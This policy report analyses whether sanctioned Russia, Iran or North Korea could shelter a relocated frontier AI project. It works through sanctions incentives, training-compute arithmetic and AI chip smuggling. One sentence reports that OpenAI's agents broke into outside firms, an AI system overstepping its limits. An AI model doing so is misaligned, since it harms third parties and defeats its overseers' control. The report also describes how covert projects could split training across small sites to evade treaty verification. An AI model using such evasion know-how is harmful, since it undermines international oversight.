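# Sanctioned states as hosts for frontier AI: Russia, Iran and North Korea

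## Why a banned AI project might look to a sanctioned state

An AI haven is a country that lets an artificial intelligence project continue work that its home government or an international agreement forbids. Such havens are hypothetical for now, because no government has yet ordered a general halt to work on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Russia, Iran and North Korea are candidates because the threat of sanctions might not deter them. Governments that wanted to enforce a halt abroad would probably turn first to economic sanctions, and these three countries are already under some of the heaviest in the world. But the same sanctions have cut them off from much of the hardware and expertise needed to build a frontier model, so they may be among the countries least able to run a banned project, even if they are the most willing to host one.

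One government or many could order a project to stop. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above a fixed size and monitor AI chips, the processors built to train and run AI models. They argue that a halt has to cover every country. By their estimate, a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A US–Chinese agreement that nobody enforced elsewhere would work until the next developer caught up, probably within a couple of years.

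Those are rough judgements about developers already at work in other countries. A relocated project, one that moves its staff, model or computing abroad to escape restrictions at home, might be quicker. Its people would have built a frontier model before, and they could bring the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on a few drives. Beyond the means to work, they would mostly need the host to leave them alone, with police not touching the machines, courts refusing to extradite them and officials turning foreign inspectors away.

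Parts of the industry now treat a slowdown as a real prospect. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports this remark alongside OpenAI's pause in training after its agents broke into outside firms.

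### Little left to lose

The threat of new sanctions deters a country through the losses they would add to those it already bears. Sheltering a banned AI project is worthwhile for a government when V > p × L, where V is the project's value to that government, L is the further loss that new sanctions would cause, and p is the probability that other governments would impose them. L is enormous for an ordinary trading country, but a country that has already lost its Western trade, its access to Western banks and its supply of Western technology can lose only what remains.

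As an invented example, suppose that a country would lose 100 units if it were completely isolated, that the project is worth 10 to it, and that hosting the project carries a one-in-three chance of that isolation. A country under no sanctions would expect to lose about 33 and would refuse the project, but a country that has already lost 90 of the 100 would expect to lose only about 3 more and would accept it.

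One reply is that the embargo lowers V as well as L. It leaves the country with little to lose, but it also keeps out chips and specialists, and a project that cannot train models is worth much less than 10. If it is worth 2, the isolated country turns it away after all.

A sanctioned country may also hope for sanctions relief, and sheltering a banned project might end that hope. If R is the value of relief and r is how much sheltering the project would reduce the chance of getting it, sheltering is worthwhile only when the project's value, V, is greater than p × L + r × R. If relief is worth 60 and the chance of getting it falls by 25 percentage points, the expected loss rises by 15, so a project worth 10 is no longer worth sheltering.

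The argument also depends on who supports the halt. China is Iran's biggest oil customer, Chinese refineries buy Russian crude, and tens of thousands of North Koreans work in China. If China joined a halt and was ready to punish holdouts, L would include all of that business, and none of the three countries could say it had little left to lose. The argument is much stronger if only Western governments support the halt.

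### Export controls and secondary sanctions

Export controls forbid selling or passing on listed goods, such as AI chips, to certain countries or buyers without a licence. They can also apply to later sales, so a dealer in a third country who resells a controlled server to a forbidden buyer also breaks the rules.

US controls also cover goods that have never been in the United States. According to Urusov's *Vital Microchip Sanctions Will Hit Russian Computing Power Hard* (2023), Washington banned the export to Russia of semiconductors made anywhere with US equipment or intellectual property in February 2022. Russia's two designers of server processors, MCST and Baikal Electronics, had relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for almost all their chips, and TSMC stopped deliveries almost at once. Switching to Chinese factories would have been difficult because they also depended on foreign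 equipment. In March 2022 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, threatened in effect to shut down SMIC, a large Chinese chipmaker, if it supplied Russia. In July 2023 Urusov thought Chinese firms would probably comply, given what US sanctions had done to Huawei, but the later trade in smuggled servers is better evidence of whether they did.

Controls can also cover services, and since 25 November 2025 the European Union has restricted the supply of AI services to the Russian government and Russian entities. Mondaq's *EU Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia* lists access to models, access to platforms for training or running them, and high-performance computing, including computing on graphics processors. The last item matters most for a relocated project, because a developer in Moscow who cannot buy chips could otherwise rent them in a foreign data centre instead of smuggling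 them in. The EU restrictions prevent such rentals only from EU suppliers.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Sanctions on Iran* distinguishes primary sanctions, which restrict the targets themselves, from secondary sanctions, which are meant to deter third parties from dealing with those targets. The US Treasury can blacklist a trader in Hong Kong or a bank in Dubai over a deal that involves no American staff, goods or customers. It can also freeze the firm's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it. Most firms that have to choose between the Iranian and American markets give up the Iranian one.

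In August 2026 the Treasury extended this threat to Iran's technology supply chains. Cleary Trade Watch's *U.S. Government Announces Operation Economic Outcast Targeting Iran* (2026) warns that such dealings can now bring sanctions even if they are entirely outside US jurisdiction. The EU has taken similar steps over Russia. The European Commission's *EU adopts 19th package of sanctions against Russia* (2025) lists transaction bans on five banks in Central Asia and trade restrictions on 12 entities in China and Hong Kong. The EU's next package, in April 2026, banned exports of computer-controlled machine tools and radios to the whole of Kyrgyzstan because traders there might send them on to Russia, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens sanctions on Russia's 'shadow fleet,' energy trade loopholes*.

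All this weakens the argument that a sanctioned state has little left to lose. The host may no longer care about further sanctions, but the brokers, shippers and banks that supply it usually do, and a project that needs thousands of chips needs all of them.

### The sanctions on each state

Russia has a veto in the UN Security Council, so the measures against it come from national governments and the EU, which is still adding to them. The EU's 21st package, in July 2026, named 218 people and entities, the most since the war in Ukraine began, and took the number of Russian banks under transaction bans above 100, as Mediafax's *UE adoptă al 21-lea pachet de sancțiuni împotriva Rusiei* reports. On 16 November the EU sanctioned another 12 people and 101 entities, including nearly 50 banks and financial institutions, according to Report's *EU Council imposes additional sanctions against 12 individuals,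 101 entities* (2026).

The United States bans nearly all US trade with Iran and blocks the Iranian government's assets in the United States, according to Psaledakis in an explainer for Reuters. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran* (2026) describes these sanctions as among the most comprehensive unilateral US sanctions on any country.

The position at the United Nations is less clear. Under the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if a party reported serious non-performance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. The sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals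 and penalise missile development, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring*.

Russia and China deny that any of this was lawful. They say the sanctions ended permanently when the resolution behind the deal expired on 18 October 2025. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed a one-year extension of the mandate for the expert panel that was to monitor the sanctions, and the committee in charge had no chair and could not work, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). Britain's ambassador replied that the sanctions still bind every member state. That may be right in law, but China, a natural source of hardware, does not recognise them.

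Nobody disputes that UN sanctions on North Korea exist. *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (Mr. Sanctions, 2026) reports that the committee that runs them amended an entry on its list as recently as 13 November 2026. But a Russian veto in March 2024 ended the UN expert panel that independently monitored the sanctions, and the panel disbanded that April. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, whose latest report is *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026).

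Binding UN resolutions passed in 2017 barred member states from letting North Koreans earn income on their territory and required them to send such workers home by 2019. According to the governments' statement, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026), between 35,600 and 101,280 are still abroad, nearly all in China and Russia, and they earned $450 million to $800 million in 2025. The wide ranges show how much is guesswork, and the governments that publish them are North Korea's opponents. But even the low figures indicate that China and Russia, both permanent members of the Security Council, do not enforce the ban at home.

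| State | Main prohibitions | Who imposes them | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Chips made with US equipment or intellectual property; EU AI services and computing; EU transactions with more than 100 banks | United States, EU and allies, since 2022 | EU still adding names; US easing some oil measures |
| Iran | Nearly all trade with the United States; arms deals and missile technology; use of assets abroad | United States; UN since September 2025 | US pressure rising since August; Russia and China reject the UN sanctions |
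| North Korea | Paid work abroad by its citizens, among other UN measures over its nuclear and missile programmes | UN; also the United States, EU, Australia and others | UN sanctions in force; no UN expert panel since April 2024 |

### Further pressure and the price of relief

Sanctions on these countries can still be tightened. The EU has imposed two rounds on Russia since July, and in August 2026 the US decided to suspend its permission for personal remittances to Iran, in place since 2012, according to Steptoe's *Treasury Launches New Broad Iran Sanctions Initiative and Expands Secondary Sanctions Risk*. But money sent to relatives is a small target, so the US has probably already sanctioned most of the larger ones inside Iran.

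The large targets that remain are the trading partners, above all China, and sanctioning them is expensive for the country that does it. When reporters asked the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, when Iran's biggest trading partners might face secondary sanctions, he gave no date. "Why would I want to blow up the global financial system?" he said, as quoted in Michigan Public's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent unveils new U.S. economic sanctions to isolate Iran* (2026). In the terms used above, L is still considerable for Iran, but p is low for the most important part of it.

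Sanctions relief is valuable, and Iran came close to it in 2026. In a mid-June memorandum, the United States committed to ending all types of sanctions as part of a final deal, according to a Congressional study reported by Legis1. The study also found that a president can waive or end most major restrictions alone after making certain certifications. On 22 June Washington issued a 60-day waiver, according to Gulf Times' *After first talks US waives oil sanctions against Iran* (2026), but by 24 August it had returned to pressure. On 1 December the talks were still deadlocked and a US naval blockade of Iranian ports was in place, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). A government that has seen relief offered and withdrawn within ten weeks has reason to discount the next offer, so r is small however large R is.

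Russia has had some sanctions relief without giving much in return. In March 2026 Washington temporarily let countries buy Russian oil stranded at sea because the war with Iran had driven prices up, according to The Kyiv Independent's *US lifts sanctions on Russian nationals, Russia-linked entities*. In October it extended a waiver for the oil company Lukoil, according to Fitzgerald's *US extends sanctions waiver on Russia's Lukoil until 2027* (2026). UA.News' *The EU is preparing a new package of sanctions against Russian businesspeople* reports that the EU does not plan to lift its sanctions until the war in Ukraine is fully over. This makes it harder to offer sanctions relief in exchange for Russian cooperation on AI. The sanctions already serve as leverage over the war, and a government that lifted them in return for Russia refusing an AI project would have less to bargain with over Ukraine.

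North Korea's government says it is not interested in the trade. In October 2026, after 11 countries and the EU issued a joint statement supporting the sanctions, its foreign ministry replied that pressure would not work and would not affect the country's position as a nuclear weapons state, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). A government that badly wanted relief might say the same in public, so the reply is weak evidence about R, but it does suggest that Pyongyang would demand a lot in return for turning a project away.

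## The chips, power and people a frontier model takes

Whether a banned project is worth sheltering depends on what it could achieve in the host country, where the main limit is the supply of AI chips. A few thousand good chips are enough to reproduce a leading model of 2023, but keeping up with the leading developers takes hundreds of thousands, and the number rises every year. The usual unit for such counts is the H100-equivalent, which is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022. A newer chip may count as two or more.

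### How long a training run takes

Training adjusts a model's weights through an enormous number of small calculations. Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The length of a run follows from a simple division:

training time = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

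Training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI computing. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 145 days to do that much computation and would draw about 130 megawatts (MW). Each H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so at 40% utilisation the cluster would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and finish in 12.5 million seconds.

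The power figure comes from a separate estimate for the same model, Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, or about 1.26 kilowatts per chip, and cost $490 million. But 246 million hours spread over 100,000 chips is about 102 days, not 145. The two estimates agree only if utilisation was about 56%, which is high, or if xAI did some of the work with less precise numbers, which the same chips process faster. Neither estimate comes from xAI, so results from the formula are rough.

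A poorly equipped host would lose a lot of time to low utilisation. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for Chinese developers training on the H800, a chip with the H100's peak speed but slower memory and links to other chips. At 20% utilisation, a run the size of Grok 4's would take 290 days on 100,000 chips.

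A project with too few chips cannot make up the shortfall just by training for longer, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Beyond a certain length, a run loses more from its early start than it gains from the extra time. The best length in years is 1/k, where k is the sum of the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors for hardware and algorithms. Epoch AI puts those factors at 1.35 for hardware and 3 for algorithms, and arrives at a limit of about nine months. For a host that cannot buy better chips, only the algorithms improve, and the same calculation gives about 11 months.

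For a given time limit, the formula gives the minimum number of chips. To finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in nine months, a project needs about 54,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, or about 107,000 at 20%.

### GPT-4, Grok 4 and the models of 2026

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a twenty-fifth as much as Grok 4. Epoch AI describes the training compute of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as similar to GPT-4's, at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The cluster of 100,000 H100s would finish a training run of GPT-4's size in six days, and 5,000 H100s would take just under four months.

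The largest AI data centres now far exceed what either model needed for training. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November, with about 1,037 MW for its computing hardware, ahead of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 with about 946 MW. These estimates are based on satellite images, permits and company statements, and about 80% of them should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Colossus 2 probably has more computing power than New Carlisle, since Epoch AI projected 1.1 million H100-equivalents there by July. At 40% utilisation, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about 13 days.

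There is no well-supported figure for the models of 2026. In September, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. *My picture of the present in AI*, on the forum LessWrong, gives an informal estimate of about 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud. The estimate uses the formula above, by which 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% utilisation give about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP if the developer uses 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's peak speed. This is a guess at what the companies could have done with their hardware, and nobody outside them knows what they did. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, also on LessWrong, gives the same 1.3 × 10²⁷ for 2026 and projects 2 × 10²⁸ by 2028. At the speed assumed for Grok 4, the cluster of 100,000 H100s would need almost 16 years to complete a run of the size projected for 2028.

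The size of a training run is also an imperfect measure of a model's capability. Each earlier GPT release was roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of initial training to continue the pattern. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI instead focused on the later training of a smaller model and used less computing in total than for GPT-4.5.

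### Four aims for a relocated project

A relocated project might try to repeat a 2023-class model such as GPT-4, match a 2025-class model such as Grok 4, keep up with the frontier as it advances, or continue from weights it brings. The table shows the hardware each option needs for a nine-month main run, assuming 40% utilisation for full training runs and 10% for post-training (further training of an already trained model).

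| Aim | Computing for the main run | H100s needed | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a 2023-class model | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | about 2,100 | about 3 MW |
| Match a 2025-class model | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 54,000 | about 70 MW |
| Stay at the moving frontier | perhaps 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, then rising | about 140,000, then rising | about 175 MW, then rising |
| Continue from its own weights | 10²⁵ FLOP of post-training (invented example) | about 4,300 | about 5 MW |

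Few projects would move abroad to reproduce a 2023-class model, because better ones can be downloaded free. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were only four months behind the best closed ones. Much the same is therefore true of a 2025-class model. A halt might end new releases, but people around the world would still have the copies they had already downloaded. Training such a model from scratch would mainly give the host's engineers practice, so other governments should worry most about projects that aim to stay at the frontier or to build on weights they already have.

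A project that brings its weights skips the most demanding step, the months in which tens of thousands of chips have to work together. It still needs computing for post-training and for inference, which means running the model. Much post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of between 1% and 20% for this work in different parts of their analysis. The 10²⁵ FLOP in the table is illustrative, and judging by GPT-5, a leading developer may want far more.

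Inference alone takes few chips. Developers do not publish the sizes of their best models, but a model with 7 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fit on about 90 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. With some room for working data, a project could run it on perhaps 15 ordinary servers of eight chips each. That is enough to use and study the model, but far too little to improve it quickly.

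### Experiments and inference

The final training run, which produces the released model, is only a small part of the work. Before that run, a developer trains many smaller models to see which ideas still work at larger scales. It also generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that final runs took 9.6% of it. They found shares of 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that had disclosed their spending in order to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

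Experimentation greatly lengthens the schedule of a project with few chips. A project with 54,000 H100s could complete the final run for a 2025-class model in nine months. If it experimented in the same proportion to the final run as OpenAI, the whole programme would take nearly eight years on the same chips. At MiniMax's proportion, it would take a little over three years.

A relocated team might do better because it would already know which ideas had worked. Denain and Wu looked for this effect among developers that follow the leaders. MiniMax fits the expectation and Z.ai does not, but Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion. In any case, experience would help the team most in repeating its last model, and it would have to experiment again to build the next one.

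Running a model, known as inference, can take more computing in total than training it, because inference continues for as long as the model is in use. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, while inference takes about two per weight for each token the model reads or writes. Inference has therefore used as much computing as the training run once the model has processed three times as many tokens in use as in training. OpenAI serves about a billion people, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and research and development.

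A secret project would have few customers and could save most of that half. It would still need inference for reinforcement learning, for generating synthetic data and for AI agents that do some of the research. Those agents could use as many chips as the project had.

A developer's whole stock of chips is therefore a better measure of what frontier development requires. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic 1.2 million. SpaceXAI had the fewest of the five developers covered, at 615,000. A host with 100,000 would have had about a sixth of SpaceXAI's computing power and about 6% of OpenAI's.

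### Better algorithms and a fixed stock of chips

Better model designs, data and training methods keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year, with a 90% range of two to six. Some estimates are much higher for followers, who only have to match what another developer has already achieved. One LessWrong post is titled *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*.

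That figure is fragile. Its author concedes that some of the models behind it amount to little more than one data point, and the analysis leaves out closed models whose training compute is unknown. The author expects this omission to make the estimate too low. The choice of rate matters enormously for a host with few chips, as the number of H100s needed to match Grok 4 in a nine-month run shows:

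| Yearly gain from algorithms | At Grok 4's release | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 54,000 | 18,000 | 6,000 |
| 6 times | 54,000 | 9,000 | 1,500 |
| 60 times | 54,000 | 900 | 15 |

Nobody seems likely to train a model as good as Grok 4 on 15 chips in mid-2027, so a rate of 60 probably cannot last two years in a row. Followers also catch up partly by copying, through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to do this. Distillation requires access to a stronger model, so a halt that cut off that access would slow followers down, except for a project that had brought a strong model of its own.

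Falling requirements do not let a host with a fixed stock of chips keep up, because the leading developers use the better algorithms too and also add chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose that a host matches the frontier today and then gets no more chips. After t years it can match only the frontier of some earlier date, and its lag is

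lag = t × ln g / (ln g + ln a)

where g is the yearly growth in frontier training compute and a is the yearly gain from algorithms. With g at 5 and a at 3, the host falls behind by about seven months every year. If a is 6, it loses a little under six months a year, and even at 60 it loses more than three.

Growth at the frontier may slow. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs account for about a third of past growth, and that runs will reach the nine-month limit around 2027. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If training runs grew only that fast, the host would still fall behind by more than five months a year at the threefold rate.

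If a halt held everywhere else, g would be 1, so the frontier would stand still and the lag would stop growing. A host with a tenth of the computing behind the best existing model could match it after about two years of threefold annual gains, and then overtake it. But gains of that size come from a period when the leading developers spent billions of dollars a year on experiments. A halt would stop much of that work, and the host would have to find most of the improvements itself with the same few chips.

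### Keeping a cluster running

During training, each group of chips processes its own share of the data, and all the groups must combine their results before the next step. This happens many thousands of times, and one slow connection delays the whole run. Text inference needs far less traffic between servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using this difference to verify compliance with a treaty. Inspectors would let 128 chips, for example, communicate freely with each other but restrict their connection to the outside, so that they could run inference but could not efficiently join a large training run. Servers smuggled in without fast switches and cables have much the same limitation.

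Several sites can share a training run if engineers reduce the amount of data exchanged between them. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run, and they expect treaty violators to work this way because small sites are easier to hide. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. It expects ordinary developers to build larger sites first, but a covert project has more reason to accept the added difficulty of splitting a run.

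Processors use only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, according to Epoch AI. Servers, network equipment, cooling and losses take the rest, so Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 2.5 to estimate the total. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 175 MW of capacity, even if average use is 130 MW. The supply also has to be steady, because a power cut stops the training run, and engineers then have to restart it from the last saved copy and repeat the work done since.

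Chinese chips would need more power for the same work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW, with a capital cost of $6.4 billion. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly two and a half times the figure for Colossus 2. The software is also weaker. Most AI developers already know CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, while Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese alternatives as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. Chinese developers can train on domestic chips, at some extra cost, when they cannot get Western ones. A sanctioned host could do the same, but a relocated team used to Nvidia hardware would first have to rewrite and test much of its code.

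Chips in large clusters also fail. If one chip in ten failed each year, a cluster of 100,000 would lose about 27 a day and almost 4,000 over a 145-day run. An ordinary customer can return faulty parts to the manufacturer, but a sanctioned one has to buy spares in advance or strip them from other servers, so its stock of smuggled chips shrinks unless it keeps smuggling in more. It may also struggle to get software updates and technical help.

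The staff who deal with all this may not be the people who design and train the models. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. MiniMax does all its research on rented machines, according to Denain and Wu. Researchers who fled such a company would know how to train a frontier model, and some would know how to keep a run going when machines fail. But few would have built a data centre, balanced its cooling or replaced thousands of chips in a running data centre. The host would need to supply those engineers, or the project would have to recruit them from the cloud companies too.

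## Smuggled AI servers: the 2024 shipments to Russia and the trade into China

AI chips can get past export controls in large numbers. In 2024 an Indian drug company sent Russia enough servers to train a model the size of GPT-4, apparently without breaking Indian law. The trade into China has been far larger and may have supplied enough chips for a frontier model, though China has advantages as a buyer that Russia, Iran and North Korea mostly lack.

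### An Indian drug company's exports to Russia

On 27 October 2024, Bloomberg Law's *An Indian Pharma Firm Is Sending Nvidia Chips to Russia at War* (2024) reported that Shreya Life Sciences, a Mumbai pharmaceutical company that has long sold medicines in Russia, had also become a large exporter of AI hardware. The full report, which The Edge Malaysia reprinted, relies on records from two firms that track trade, ImportGenius and NBD. These records show that Shreya sent 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August 2024 for about $300 million, an average of $260,000 each. Each server holds eight AI chips, and all 998 servers for which the reporters found specifications had Nvidia's H100.

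The servers seem to have come to India from Malaysia. India imported 1,407 of the same model from there between March and August, about 300 more than Shreya sent on. The shipping documents list a Dell subsidiary in India as the buyer and another in Singapore as the supplier. Dell told Bloomberg that it had stopped selling in Russia in February 2022 and that it acts against partners who break export rules.

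The records trace the servers to two trading companies in Russia, I.S. and Main Chain, but no further. Main Chain has existed only since January 2023, and its director previously headed a tourism agency and a tour operator. It describes itself as an importer and wholesaler of computer equipment, so it was probably not the final user. The records do not identify the final users or show how many there were. They also do not show whether anyone installed the servers in one place, with the fast switches and cables that a large training run needs. The servers could have gone into a single AI cluster, been split into a few racks each for dozens of banks, ministries and internet companies, or been resold to another country.

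The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Takes Aim at Third-Country Sanctions Evaders and Russian Producers* (2024) gives a much lower figure, putting Shreya's shipments of US-trademarked technology since 2023 at "tens of millions of dollars". The Treasury did not count the servers or explain the difference. At Bloomberg's average price, $99 million, the top of that range, would cover about 380 servers, or some 3,000 chips. Bloomberg's figure is probably the better guide because it comes from itemised records, but it is one news organisation's reading of commercial trade data.

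### What 8,900 H100s could train

At eight chips each, 1,111 servers hold 8,888 H100s. By the formula for training time, the chips could complete a run of GPT-4's size (2 × 10²⁵ FLOP) in about 65 days at 40% utilisation, or 72 days counting only the 998 confirmed servers. A run of Grok 4's size (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) would take all 8,888 chips about four and a half years, or almost nine at 20% utilisation, which may be more realistic for a cluster without the manufacturer's support.

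Those times are based on the original models' training methods. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing required by a factor of three each year, 8,888 H100s could match Grok 4 in a nine-month run starting around March 2027. Engineers in Russia would need to have kept up with the best methods elsewhere, and the model would be well behind the frontier by the time it was finished.

The same servers would be much more useful to a relocated project that brought its own model weights. They could provide about twice the compute needed for the invented example of 10²⁵ FLOP of post-training over nine months. If used only for inference, they could run about 70 copies of a model with 7 trillion weights, with 15 servers for each copy. The servers would need about 16 MW of power capacity.

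### Legal in India, sanctioned by Washington

India has not joined the US and EU sanctions on Russia, and it opposes sanctions that the United Nations has not approved. An Indian company could sell the servers to a Russian one without breaking Indian law, even though they were on American and European lists of restricted goods. The resale may still have broken US export controls. The Wire's *US-Accused Entities Don't Violate India Law, Working to Sensitise* reports that, a few days after the Bloomberg report, India's foreign ministry spokesman said the companies Washington had accused had not violated Indian laws and the government was working to "sensitise" businesses to export controls.

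On 30 October 2024, three days after the story appeared, the Treasury sanctioned 275 people and entities in 17 jurisdictions, including Shreya. *FAQ 1198* (2024), from the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, shows that the Treasury also sanctioned the importer Main Chain, spelled "Mein Chein" in the FAQ, but still allowed trade with Shreya in medicines. Together, the Treasury and the State Department sanctioned 19 Indian companies and two Indian nationals that day. A US official quoted by VOA said Washington had been "very direct and blunt" with India and would act against Indian companies if talks with the Indian government brought no progress.

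Britain was slower to sanction Shreya's sister exporter, Hayers Infotech, which has the same Mumbai address and also sold to Main Chain. By Bloomberg's count, the two exporters together had sent Russia $434 million worth of high-tech goods since February 2022. The *Financial Sanctions Notice* (2025) from OFSI, the British Treasury's sanctions office, records an asset freeze on Hayers on 12 September 2025, more than a year after the server shipments. Shreya was still on the US sanctions list at the end of December 2025, according to OFAC's *Sanctions List Search*, with a note that firms dealing with the company risk secondary sanctions.

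All these measures came after the servers had left India. They may have stopped later shipments by the same companies, but they did nothing about the hardware already in Russia.

Shreya also had unusually little reason to fear sanctions. In the financial year 2022–23 it owed 7.6 billion rupees, 85% of it to Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank that funds the arms industry and is itself under sanctions. Its website listed Russia first among its six major markets. A company in that position would lose more by falling out with its Russian creditor than by losing access to American banks.

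### How Epoch AI counts the chips in China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules in October 2023. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's computing capacity, about 3% of the world's, and 74 times the number of chips in Shreya's servers.

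Nobody can count these chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, one based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which it calls diversion, and the other on their sale inside China. Every smuggled chip has to go through both steps, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

To estimate diversion to China, Epoch AI compiled the publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and chips that never reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that authorities and journalists had detected about a quarter of the trade, which gives a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

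The estimate depends most on the detection rate, for which there is little evidence. Epoch AI's report gives a range of 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note. With 200,000 chips in credible cases, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at 10%. Epoch AI based its central value partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators detect 25% and 33% of cases respectively. It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier shipments. That is plausible, but tax evasion is only loosely comparable to chip smuggling.

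Epoch AI estimated resale by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. *The Wall Street Journal* had found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and *The New York Times* had found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI therefore assumed between 38 and 150 sellers for 2024, and a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025, when fewer reports gave numbers. It assumed that each seller sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It also assumed that brokers handle about 82% of the trade, and raised its estimate to cover the rest. This method gives a median of about 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

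Epoch AI combined the two methods in a simulation that repeatedly drew random values for each uncertain quantity and averaged the two results, giving more weight to diversion. The combined median is still closer to the resale figure, because both distributions have long upper tails and averaging them raises the median. The combined interval is narrower than either method gives alone, but this is less reassuring because the methods are not fully independent. Some of the same cases appear in both.

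### Supermicro and Megaspeed

Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged diversion. The larger involves Supermicro, an American server manufacturer. The US Department of Justice has charged several Supermicro employees with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to an intermediary that sent them to China, and has arrested a company executive. Epoch AI estimates that about 80,000 chips were diverted, equivalent to 141,000 H100s because about half were B200s, a newer and faster model.

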